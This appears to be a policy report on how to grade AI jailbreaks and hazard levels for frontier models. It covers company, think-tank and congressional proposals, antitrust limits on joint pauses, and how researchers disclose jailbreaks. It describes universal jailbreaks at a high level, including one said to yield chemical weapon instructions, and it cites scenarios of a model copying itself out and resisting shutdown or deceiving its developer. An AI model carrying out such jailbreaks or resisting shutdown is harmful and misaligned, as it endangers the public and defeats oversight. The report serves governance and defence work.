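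Published criteria would give researchers and companies something specific to argue about, such as whether a jailbreak deserves 2 or 3 for breadth. Experience with CVSS suggests they would still often disagree. In the study by Wunder and colleagues, most of the users who rated the same software flaws twice changed at least one severity rating, even without the competing interests of a researcher who wants credit and a company that wants to avoid bad publicity.

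A CJS rater scores four axes, compared with eight questions in CVSS version 3.1, so there are fewer chances for error. But small differences add up. If one rater is a point stricter than another on all four axes, their totals differ by 4. With axes from 0 to 4, the four levels above CJS-0 cover 16 points, an average of four each, so the two raters would usually end up a full level apart. On an exponential scale, one would then be rating the jailbreak as several times more serious than the other does.

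Raters are likely to disagree about discoverability as Anthropic has worded it. A jailbreak scores zero if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Suppose a researcher finds a simple trick in an afternoon and tells only the developer. Under this wording, one rater could give it zero because the report is confidential, and another could give it the full score because anybody might find the same trick.

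The second rater has the better case, because confidentiality gives little protection when other people can easily find the same technique. Anthropic could fix the wording by having raters score how hard the technique is to find and record separately whether it has leaked.

Confidentiality also affects researchers' incentives. If a company based its rewards on CJS levels, a researcher who spent months finding an obscure jailbreak and reported it privately would get no credit for discoverability, while one who reported a technique already circulating online would get full credit. This is logical because the scale measures present danger, but a company that wants private reports should probably not base its rewards on these levels.

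Before adopting the scale, the Glasswing partners could measure agreement by giving the same 20 jailbreak reports to raters at several companies and to some outsiders, then comparing the scores. Raters would also need worked examples like those for CVSS. These are harder to write for jailbreaks because a full example may help attackers, so the best ones may have to be limited to vetted raters.

### The four axes proposed by CNAS

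On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS had proposed its own four axes for judging a jailbreak:

- Universality: whether it works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth: whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is, from things people can already obtain to severe harms otherwise out of their reach.
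- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from a single sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Three of these correspond roughly to axes in Anthropic's draft: unlocks to capability gain, universality to breadth, and diffusion to discoverability. The two proposals appeared within about a week of each other, and their similarity suggests that the basic questions are not very controversial.

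The CNAS scale has an axis for depth, and Anthropic's draft does not. Britain's AI Security Institute extended its jailbreak of Fable 5 from single exchanges to tasks with several steps, which would have raised the jailbreak's depth score on the CNAS scale. Under Anthropic's draft, one rater might raise the score for ease of weaponisation, because the model does more of the work, or for breadth, because the technique covers more stages of an attack. Another rater might change neither score. As models take on longer tasks without supervision, depth should probably have its own axis.

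CNAS has no axis for the effort of turning a jailbreak into an attack. Its diffusion axis covers part of that effort, since a technique that takes great skill to reproduce is available to fewer people. But a published prompt that works only once in 200 attempts would rank near the top for diffusion, while Anthropic's raters would mark it down for ease of weaponisation.

The CNAS axes also cover more than cyberattacks. Suppose a jailbreak gives novices serious help with a biological weapon but produces only ordinary hacking advice. It would rank high for unlocks on the CNAS axes, but it would be rated CJS-0 because its capability gain on that scale would be zero. A reader who forgot that CJS covers only cyber risk might assume the jailbreak was harmless. Anthropic's method would need changes to work for biology, because raters can compare hacking output with scanners and public exploit tools,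 but biology has no equivalent set of tools for a quick comparison.

CNAS gives no scores, formula or final levels. This avoids the problems of adding scores from different axes, but it gives officials no overall rating to act on. Two agencies could agree that a jailbreak was narrow, deep, dangerous and known to few people, and still disagree on whether to withdraw the model.

### Assessment by government agencies

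CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, to run a standing process for jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models across the industry, judge its severity, share the findings within the government and decide when the public can be told.

Testing on many companies' models is the strongest part of the proposal. Scoring capability gain requires knowing what other models can do, and a developer can normally test only the public versions of its rivals' products. CAISI already tests models before release, so it could make a fuller comparison. Reproducing the variants also matters, because a report usually demonstrates one result and the rater has to find out whether the technique would produce something much worse.

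CNAS also recommends that the agencies meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because the balance can shift quickly. By January 2026 Anthropic had a defence that went through over 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February the AI Security Institute developed a stronger way of finding jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results involve different companies' defences, so they don't measure the change precisely, but they suggest that discoverability also changes as methods improve. A jailbreak that took months to find in January might take an afternoon by summer, and its score would then be out of date even if nobody had leaked it.

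After the assessment, the government would match its response to the danger. The options CNAS lists range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with broader safeguard repairs and identity checks for users in between. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. CNAS does not tie particular responses to particular ratings, so companies would still have to guess when the government would order a shutdown. CNAS also acknowledges that the process would only inform the government's decisions.

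If researchers needed government permission to publish, they would lose their main way to pressure a developer that ignored them. A deadline would help, because researchers could then publish at least a general warning if neither the developer nor the agencies had acted by that date. The agencies would also need enough staff to issue ratings quickly, since a late rating would be of little use to a company that had to respond within hours.

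### What a severity level leaves out

CVSS users have learned that severity alone is a poor guide to urgency. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Resilient Cyber says CVSS severity doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet or whether attackers can automate the exploit.

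The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) fills one of these gaps by estimating the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 features of each flaw and its circumstances. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that used version 3 could get the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.

Neither Anthropic's draft nor the CNAS proposal has an axis for whether criminals are already using a jailbreak. Discoverability and diffusion show only who could use it. Developers are well placed to add this information because requests to a hosted model pass through the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, which can search for a known technique. A software company often can't see what happens on its customers' machines. A jailbreak rated CJS-2 that appears in hundreds of accounts may need attention before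 a CJS-3 that only its discoverer has used.

The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one technique whose possible damage is far greater against an agent that controls a company's live computer systems than against a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't judge this for every customer, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, because most organisations never did so with CVSS.

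OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, is developing a wider scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers problems such as corrupted training data and misbehaving agents as well as manipulated models, and it includes SSVC's decision method. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS, NIST and the NSA. Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a founding member, describes AIVSS as the most natural place for a jailbreak standard and warns against a separate scale for every developer and regulator.

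### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, had also proposed a rating system. The CVSS-style system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, which is unsurprising because Anthropic and several of its drafting partners belong to the Forum.

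OpenAI is also a member. Its participation would be especially valuable because, according to Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. If both companies rated incoming reports on one scale, researchers could compare how they treated similar findings.

A shared rating would also help members of the Frontier Model Forum sort the jailbreak warnings they already exchange. Each recipient would still have to rescore the jailbreak for its own model, because a technique that unlocks expert-level hacking in one company's model may unlock nothing new in a weaker one.

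The hardest part of copying CVSS is settling disputed scores. A software vendor and the US government's vulnerability database can publish different scores for the same flaw, and customers can read the description and decide which to believe. With jailbreaks, companies have good reason to keep the technique secret, so customers usually can't check either score. If a developer rates a jailbreak CJS-1 and the researcher who found it rates it CJS-3, someone with access to both the technique and the model has to repeat the test to settle the dispute.

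## Hazard levels proposed from outside the companies

A body that settled disputes between developers and researchers would need a scale that neither side had written. Experts who met at Oxford in 2025 outlined a possible scale of this kind for whole AI systems. By December 2026, a US senator had proposed official hazard levels, the White House had its own unpublished framework, and Congress had three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

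### Tiers based on probability and harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts at Oxford preferred tiers of the form "X% chance of Y harm", with harm measured in deaths, money or another countable unit. A rater places each estimate on a grid of likelihood and severity, and each region of the grid is a tier, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable".

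In the paper's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. For relatively insignificant harm, an 85% chance is acceptable and a 95% chance is not. These figures are only examples, but they show how precise the estimates would have to be. Two careful teams could easily put the same risk at 1% and 5%, and so disagree about whether it is acceptable.

The group thought numbers would work best for cyberattacks. Security teams already record attacks, which gives raters a baseline. Attackers will also probably use AI to break into weak systems before hardened ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones. Numbers are harder to produce for loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary enormously, and are perhaps impossible to produce for damage to fundamental rights.

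Where numbers don't work, Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios. For example, a model that copied itself out of a laboratory and resisted every attempt to shut it down would be in the top tier, while one that copied itself out but stopped when told to would be in a lower tier. If scenarios don't work either, raters test what the model can do, which is mostly what companies do already.

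This order of preference is sensible, but it would produce tiers that nobody can compare across dangers. A "dangerous" rating would mean a probability for cyberattacks and a stage in a scenario for loss of control. If one model were rated dangerous for cyberattacks and another for loss of control, a regulator with time to inspect only one couldn't use the ratings to choose between them.

A developer would rate a model before, during and after training. The first rating, based on the planned computing power, data and design, would come early enough for protection against theft to be ready when training began. A model could also move up a tier after release even if the model itself had not changed, for instance if somebody discovered a new jailbreak.

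### Two ways to attach safeguards

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways of choosing safeguards for each tier. One is a risk budget, in which the company may use any safeguards as long as the remaining risk is low enough. The other is a mandate, in which a regulator lists the safeguards for each tier and every company must adopt them, whatever they cost.

Suppose the highest acceptable risk is a 1% chance per year that a model contributes to an attack costing $1 billion, and a new model starts at 4%. Under a risk budget, the company might add a filter that halves the risk and identity checks that halve it again, to 1%. Caputo and colleagues would also require a safety buffer that reflects the possible error in the measurements. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the company would need another safeguard to bring the risk down to 0.5%.

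A risk budget gives companies a reason to invent cheaper safeguards, but it only works if someone can show, for example, that a filter halves the risk. Caputo and colleagues accept that mandates may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. They suggest that protecting model weights from theft might be worth requiring whatever it costs. Mandates would also do more to establish a common scale, since two companies with models in the same tier would have the same duties.

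Neither method would help if attackers could remove the safeguards. A sufficiently capable model might then be unacceptable whatever safeguards its developer added.

The participants debated whether a model's benefits should count in its favour, but nobody had a good way to weigh faster economic growth or a possible cancer treatment against deaths in a terrorist attack. Caputo and colleagues recommend that tiers deal only with harm until the measurements improve. The participants also did not settle who should run the process. They agreed that the current mix of companies, auditors and governments was probably not the best, but were unsure what should replace it. Companies know their models best, while governments know more about which hostile groups could use them. Caputo and colleagues conclude that the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept.

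### Senator Kelly's hazard scale

On November 17, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, announced a plan for the US government to set the hazard levels, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Two months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had asked the Senate for binding government standards.

Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that without a "common measuring stick" for AI, which doesn't yet exist, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them and courts have more trouble deciding who is liable. Under the plan, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control,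 with safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for putting them into practice.

Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to the models and facilities, and would test whether each model's safeguards matched its level while the company was still building it. Under every company framework, the developer usually rates its own model, and the examiners would address that problem. Kelly would also require defence contractors to disclose known risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

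The plan does not specify how many levels there should be or what would put a model in each one. Those are the hardest decisions, and six months is a short time to make them, given that the Frontier Model Forum's members still have no cut-off for "significant" help with a biological weapon. The agencies would have some advantages over the Forum, because they know more about attackers and don't sell the models they would be grading. They could also test a draft on cases such as the attack on Hugging Face. If the draft put the models involved at a level whose safeguards would not have contained them, that level would be too lenient.

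Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had released similar principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set the standards, with stricter review for models that have dangerous abilities or can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls. Government and private testers would examine models continuously. A committee aide suggested that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while private testers might be able to check whether agents deceive their operators. The principles also cover open-source models, but they are not yet a bill.

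### How nuclear hazard categories work

Kelly's model for the scale is the Department of Energy's system for its own nuclear facilities, together with biosafety levels. The department has three hazard categories, based on how far the consequences of an accident could reach:

- Category 1: significant consequences beyond the boundary of the site
- Category 2: significant consequences on the site, beyond the immediate area
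- Category 3: significant consequences only close to the accident

Category 1 is mainly for large reactors. For most other facilities, staff first list the radioactive materials in the building. A departmental standard gives cut-off quantities for each material. If there are several materials, staff divide each quantity by its cut-off and add the results. In an invented example, the category 2 cut-offs are 1,000 grams for one material and 200 grams for another. A building with 600 grams of the first and 100 grams of the second scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Because the total is above 1, the building is in category 2, although neither material would have put it there alone.

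Staff can adjust the result for physical facts, such as whether a fire could spread the material. They cannot lower the category to account for good filters or sprinklers, because the category describes what could happen if those failed. The contractor that runs the facility does the calculation and writes a safety analysis, which must be more thorough in higher categories. The department must approve the analysis.

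Much of this procedure would suit AI. A company could use a published method to work out its model's level, without counting safeguards, and a government examiner could check the company's work. The Frontier Model Forum already separates a model's abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards, so the companies should find this approach familiar.

The comparison with nuclear hazards is much weaker when it comes to measurement. Instruments can measure how much plutonium is in a building, but not how much a model could help an attacker. The computing power used in training is the easiest thing to count, and some laws already use it to decide which models they cover, but a small model trained on virus data could be more dangerous in biology than a much larger one. Tests measure ability more directly, though Caputo and colleagues point out that they give only a lower bound, because testers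 may fail to bring out everything a model can do. Users can also make a model more capable after release by connecting it to better tools.

Adding the fractions would not work either. The department can add up different radioactive materials because it can convert them all into doses of radiation. A model that is 60% of the way to the cyber cut-off and 50% of the way to the biological one would total 110% without having crossed any meaningful threshold. The agencies would probably have to give each model a separate level for each danger, as OpenAI does, and describing a model simply as "level 3" would be misleading.

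Nuclear categories also distinguish consequences on the site from those off it, which is possible because the material is in one place and one operator is responsible for it. By contrast, an AI developer can serve the same model to millions of people or publish its weights, after which no examiner can inspect every copy. Biosafety levels are the better comparison here because they vary with the work. A model in a locked research environment could likewise need fewer safeguards than the same model sold to the public.

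### The unpublished White House framework

The Trump administration completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, set up a classified system for assessing models' cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It also called for the government to work with industry to choose "trusted partners" that could use frontier models early.

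If the August framework is the one the order called for, it is mainly about cyberattacks and may contain nothing on biological weapons or loss of control. The classification would also be the simplest explanation for the secrecy. There are decent reasons to classify some of it, since a list of tests would show attackers which weaknesses worry the government and let developers train their models to pass. But secrecy also gives officials more freedom, because outsiders can't accuse them of departing from a threshold they haven't seen. That is a real drawback after the dispute over Fable 5, when the government shut down a model without publishing its reasons.

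Only people who have read a secret definition can use it as a common standard. Suppose the government tells two companies that their models fall below its level of concern. The companies may understand the rating, but a bank choosing between the models doesn't know what the government tested or how close either model came to the limit. A foreign regulator can't adopt the scale without seeing it, and a researcher with a new jailbreak can't tell whether it would change the rating.

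The administration could publish the levels and keep the test questions secret. The Department of Energy similarly publishes its cut-off quantities for nuclear material but not the security plans of individual sites. An AI safety fellow at the Federation of American Scientists is working on a proposal to add independent assessment and publish the criteria for trusted partners.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The name apparently refers to the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

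Auditors would make the companies' claims more believable, but like the monitors that California has proposed, they could check each company only against its own thresholds. The deadline will also probably fall before the industry's standards body launches. That body is supposed to decide how auditors qualify, so some companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has agreed on what qualifications auditors need.

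### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the government a stronger role. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's definition of catastrophic risk would remain in force alongside any federal one.

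| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most advanced models; in the July version, duties vary with the developer's size | Advanced models, before release | Frontier models, before release and before internal use |
| Who tests them | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
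| Who sets the limits | The regulator sets minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, but there are no binding federal safety standards | The government, by granting or refusing approval | The government, through binding safety standards |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the House in July; since revised | Newly introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican |

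Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four other members of the House, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The tiers in the July version were for companies, with different duties for developers of different sizes. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "AI-related development expenditures", which suggests that spending was meant to be one measure of size. Spending is easy to audit but only loosely related to danger, since a company with a modest budget could build a dangerous model by improving on somebody else's.

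The dangers in the July version resemble California's. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer that reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. California counts theft and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury, but the federal summary has no such condition. The attack on Hugging Face, which California's officials said did not have to be reported to them, could therefore have been reportable under the July version as a loss of control.

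A new under secretary of commerce would have had 180 days to write each of three sets of detailed rules, including the minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July version, objects that the bill gave this official nearly all the work but established the office with little more than a definition. An earlier draft of the wider legislation had authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. The critique also notes that the bill never mentioned CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre. The objection is serious because an office without technical staff would probably have to copy its levels from the companies.

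Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this close to a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Licensing could gradually lead to a common scale as companies learned the limits from each decision, but only if the regulator published its reasons.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the three. It is also the only one that currently has support from both parties. The Act would require models to meet the government's safety standards, let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

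CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on the rate of growth differs from a hazard level, and the two could conflict. If the leading company's model improved from 80 to 90 points on a test in a year while a smaller rival's improved from 20 to 60, a limit of 30 points a year would stop only the rival, although its model would still be far less capable. CAISI would need both kinds of limit, or a growth limit that applied only above a certain level.

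The bills also differ on whether private organisations or government staff should test the models. Private testers may be easier to recruit, but they could interpret the same requirement differently, and developers that can choose among them have a reason to pick the most lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a separate proposal, points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that if a company may release its model whenever the evaluators miss a deadline, the requirement works only if the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

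The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is how late most of it would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, or around December 2028 if Congress passed the bill in June 2027. Kelly's six-month deadline is more ambitious. A draft scale published early could be useful even before companies had to follow it.

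### Whether countries have agreed on levels

No international body appears to have adopted common hazard levels for frontier AI. Governments came closest to starting the work at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on developing shared thresholds for severe risks. China did not sign it, and the statement has not led to a common set of thresholds. At the same summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds, and that promise led to the frameworks that now differ so much.

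A network of government AI institutes began work in November 2024. Its first members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The institutes have tested models together to compare and improve their methods. A common scale would need such tests, but also agreement on which scores indicate too much danger.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, includes principles for grading risks. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. The scientists signed as individuals, so the red lines don't bind any government. The red lines also have no levels between acceptable and unacceptable.

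China's absence matters even for a purely American scale. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. If American agencies assigned a hazard level that required identity checks, an attacker could turn to a Chinese model of similar ability that had none. Any scale based on marginal risk would also have to account for those models, as Anthropic did when it used Kimi K2.7 to argue that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor.

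American agencies would find it hard to share the reasoning behind Kelly's levels, because much of it would come from intelligence about attackers. Each government could start more modestly by rating AI incidents on its own territory against published criteria, as countries already do with nuclear events. But governments could not use those criteria to rate a model that had not yet caused an incident.

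## Industry consortia that set standards without outside scrutiny

Until governments publish hazard levels, the companies themselves are most likely to write a common scale. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed one way to rate jailbreaks, and Anthropic is drafting another with its partners in Project Glasswing. Both groups know the technology well, but their members also sell the models that the scales would grade, and outsiders see little of how the groups decide.

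### What can go wrong in a closed group

The most direct danger is that members choose limits their own products pass, whether or not those limits are safe. Suppose six companies vote on the highest acceptable score in a test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks, and their models score 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Outside experts recommend a limit of 35, which would stop four of the six models. If each company supports any limit that its own model passes, the lowest limit that wins a majority is 50, and the lowest that wins a unanimous vote is 70.

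There is no public evidence that the Forum's members have done this, and the Forum has set no numerical cut-offs for dangerous abilities. But vague wording can have much the same effect. If a threshold refers only to "significant" help, each member can decide that its own model is below it, without anyone having to vote for a lenient limit.

A group can also write rules that burden companies outside it. An outside assessment that costs $10 million per model would take 0.05% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. A standard might require developers to block each new jailbreak within 48 hours. Developers who publish their models' weights couldn't comply, because they can't update copies that others have already downloaded. Such a rule may be justified, since attackers can strip the safeguards from those copies.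 But it would also remove free competitors from the market, so outsiders need to see the evidence of danger to judge why the group wants it.

Safety and commercial interests already overlap in the Forum's work. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies use the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract answers from American models to improve their own. This copying may well spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, and stopping it also protects the companies' sales.

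Secret evidence makes all of these problems harder to detect. King and Lenox warn in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can use the differences to tell careful companies from careless ones. Once they all sign the same standard, they look alike. A careless company can then improve its reputation by joining, and has little reason to do the work the standard requires.

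### What competition law allows

Agreements among competitors can also be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the two main ways courts apply it. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

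Companies that only share a severity scale probably face little antitrust risk. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, provided the companies don't also exchange prices or release dates. The risk grows when they agree on what to do at each level. If six rivals promised to hold back every model rated level 4, a court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output.

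Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers pause certain work after a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. Felstead assesses the legal risk of the scheme's four versions.

| Version | How it works | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails | High, because a court could condemn it automatically |
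| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when a model fails | Uncertain. Independent tests help the defence, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | A law orders the pause | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

Of the pauses that companies can adopt without a new law, the one with the least legal risk is also the weakest, because any company can ignore it. A credible pause requires rivals to commit to it, notify one another, allow checks and face consequences if they cheat. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

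Good intentions may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

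On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The main evidence is an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12, and the public support it received from the other companies' leaders the same day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Public statements of support are not a contract, and the court will have to decide whether they amount to an agreement.

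A 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers some protection to joint research and standard-setting. Courts must weigh the benefits of work it covers, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, and it protects standards bodies only if their procedures include openness, a balance of interests, due process and appeals. A closed group of developers would struggle to qualify, so opening up could bring the companies a legal benefit as well as public trust.

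Regulators could clarify the position. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. On February 23, 2026, they asked for public views on a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The old guidelines included safe zones, such as one for competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20%, but those would have been of little use to the leading AI developers.

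In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, most of the experts opposed a special antitrust exemption for AI safety but thought official guidance would help. One warned of a long history of industry groups "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

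Companies can probably agree by themselves on the terms, tests and ratings for a common scale, but will have trouble agreeing on a binding response. Legal caution may be one reason the Forum describes what its members have in common and lets each set its own limits.

### Who controls the two groups

The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it and fill its board, but it is unclear whether the board decides by majority or unanimously. When the Forum launched in 2023, it promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance doesn't mention an advisory board.

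By the end of July 2026, the Forum's publications list included 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, which let outsiders criticise its conclusions. The list also had five comments on US government drafts and requests for information, but it showed no comparable consultation on the Forum's own drafts, no minutes and no record of where members disagreed in a vote. The Forum also doesn't describe a way for an outside developer or researcher to appeal against one of its definitions. Outsiders can't obtain the threat data that members exchange.

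The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, but Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Under that definition, comments to regulators and testimony to Congress would qualify, even if the advice was sound.

Project Glasswing is less like a standards body. Anthropic selected the partners, offered them free use of its model and published the draft jailbreak scale. Partners that depend on Anthropic for access to Mythos may be reluctant to push for a rule that would make Anthropic's jailbreaks look worse. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google are large enough to object, and Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak despite its investment in Anthropic. It is unclear who would settle a disagreement among the partners, who pays for work on the scale, or whether a researcher could appeal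 a rating.

Anthropic published the scale as a draft, so outsiders can comment before the partners settle on a final version. If the partners published those comments with replies, as government agencies often do, readers could more easily tell whether the comments had any effect.

### The case for letting companies work together

Developers have technical knowledge that no legislature has. They have watched attackers try to misuse their models and seen which safeguards failed. Fagan expects lawmakers to use the Forum cautiously, because the technology is too new for them to manage without the industry's expertise.

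Companies can also act faster than legislatures, and a voluntary scale is easier to correct than a law. Anthropic published its jailbreak scale within days of the government lifting its controls on Fable 5. Companies also need to warn one another privately about jailbreaks that some of them haven't blocked yet.

Too much suspicion of industry cooperation also does harm. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm from legal uncertainty is the loss of useful projects that companies never start. For example, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, they may have kept to publicly released models because they feared regulators' attention. Tests before release would have been more useful, since a company can still hold back a model that fails.

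These are strong arguments for letting companies draft a scale and for keeping working jailbreaks secret. They give less reason to hide how members voted, who objected to a cut-off or how often raters disagreed, because an attacker could do very little with that information.

### How outside researchers report jailbreaks

Researchers who find jailbreaks are among the few outsiders who can check a developer's ratings with their own evidence. Most developers make this difficult. Gleave found that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

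In October 2025 Gleave's co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method that works on many requests. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work by several kinds of specialist and don't suit a disclosure programme. Gleave disagrees because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

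OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that help with CBRN weapons, but only to researchers they have accepted and who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. If a researcher finds a technique that works on both companies' models and reports it to one of them, it is legally unclear whether the researcher may warn the other. The companies also grade the reports themselves, against criteria the researchers can't see.

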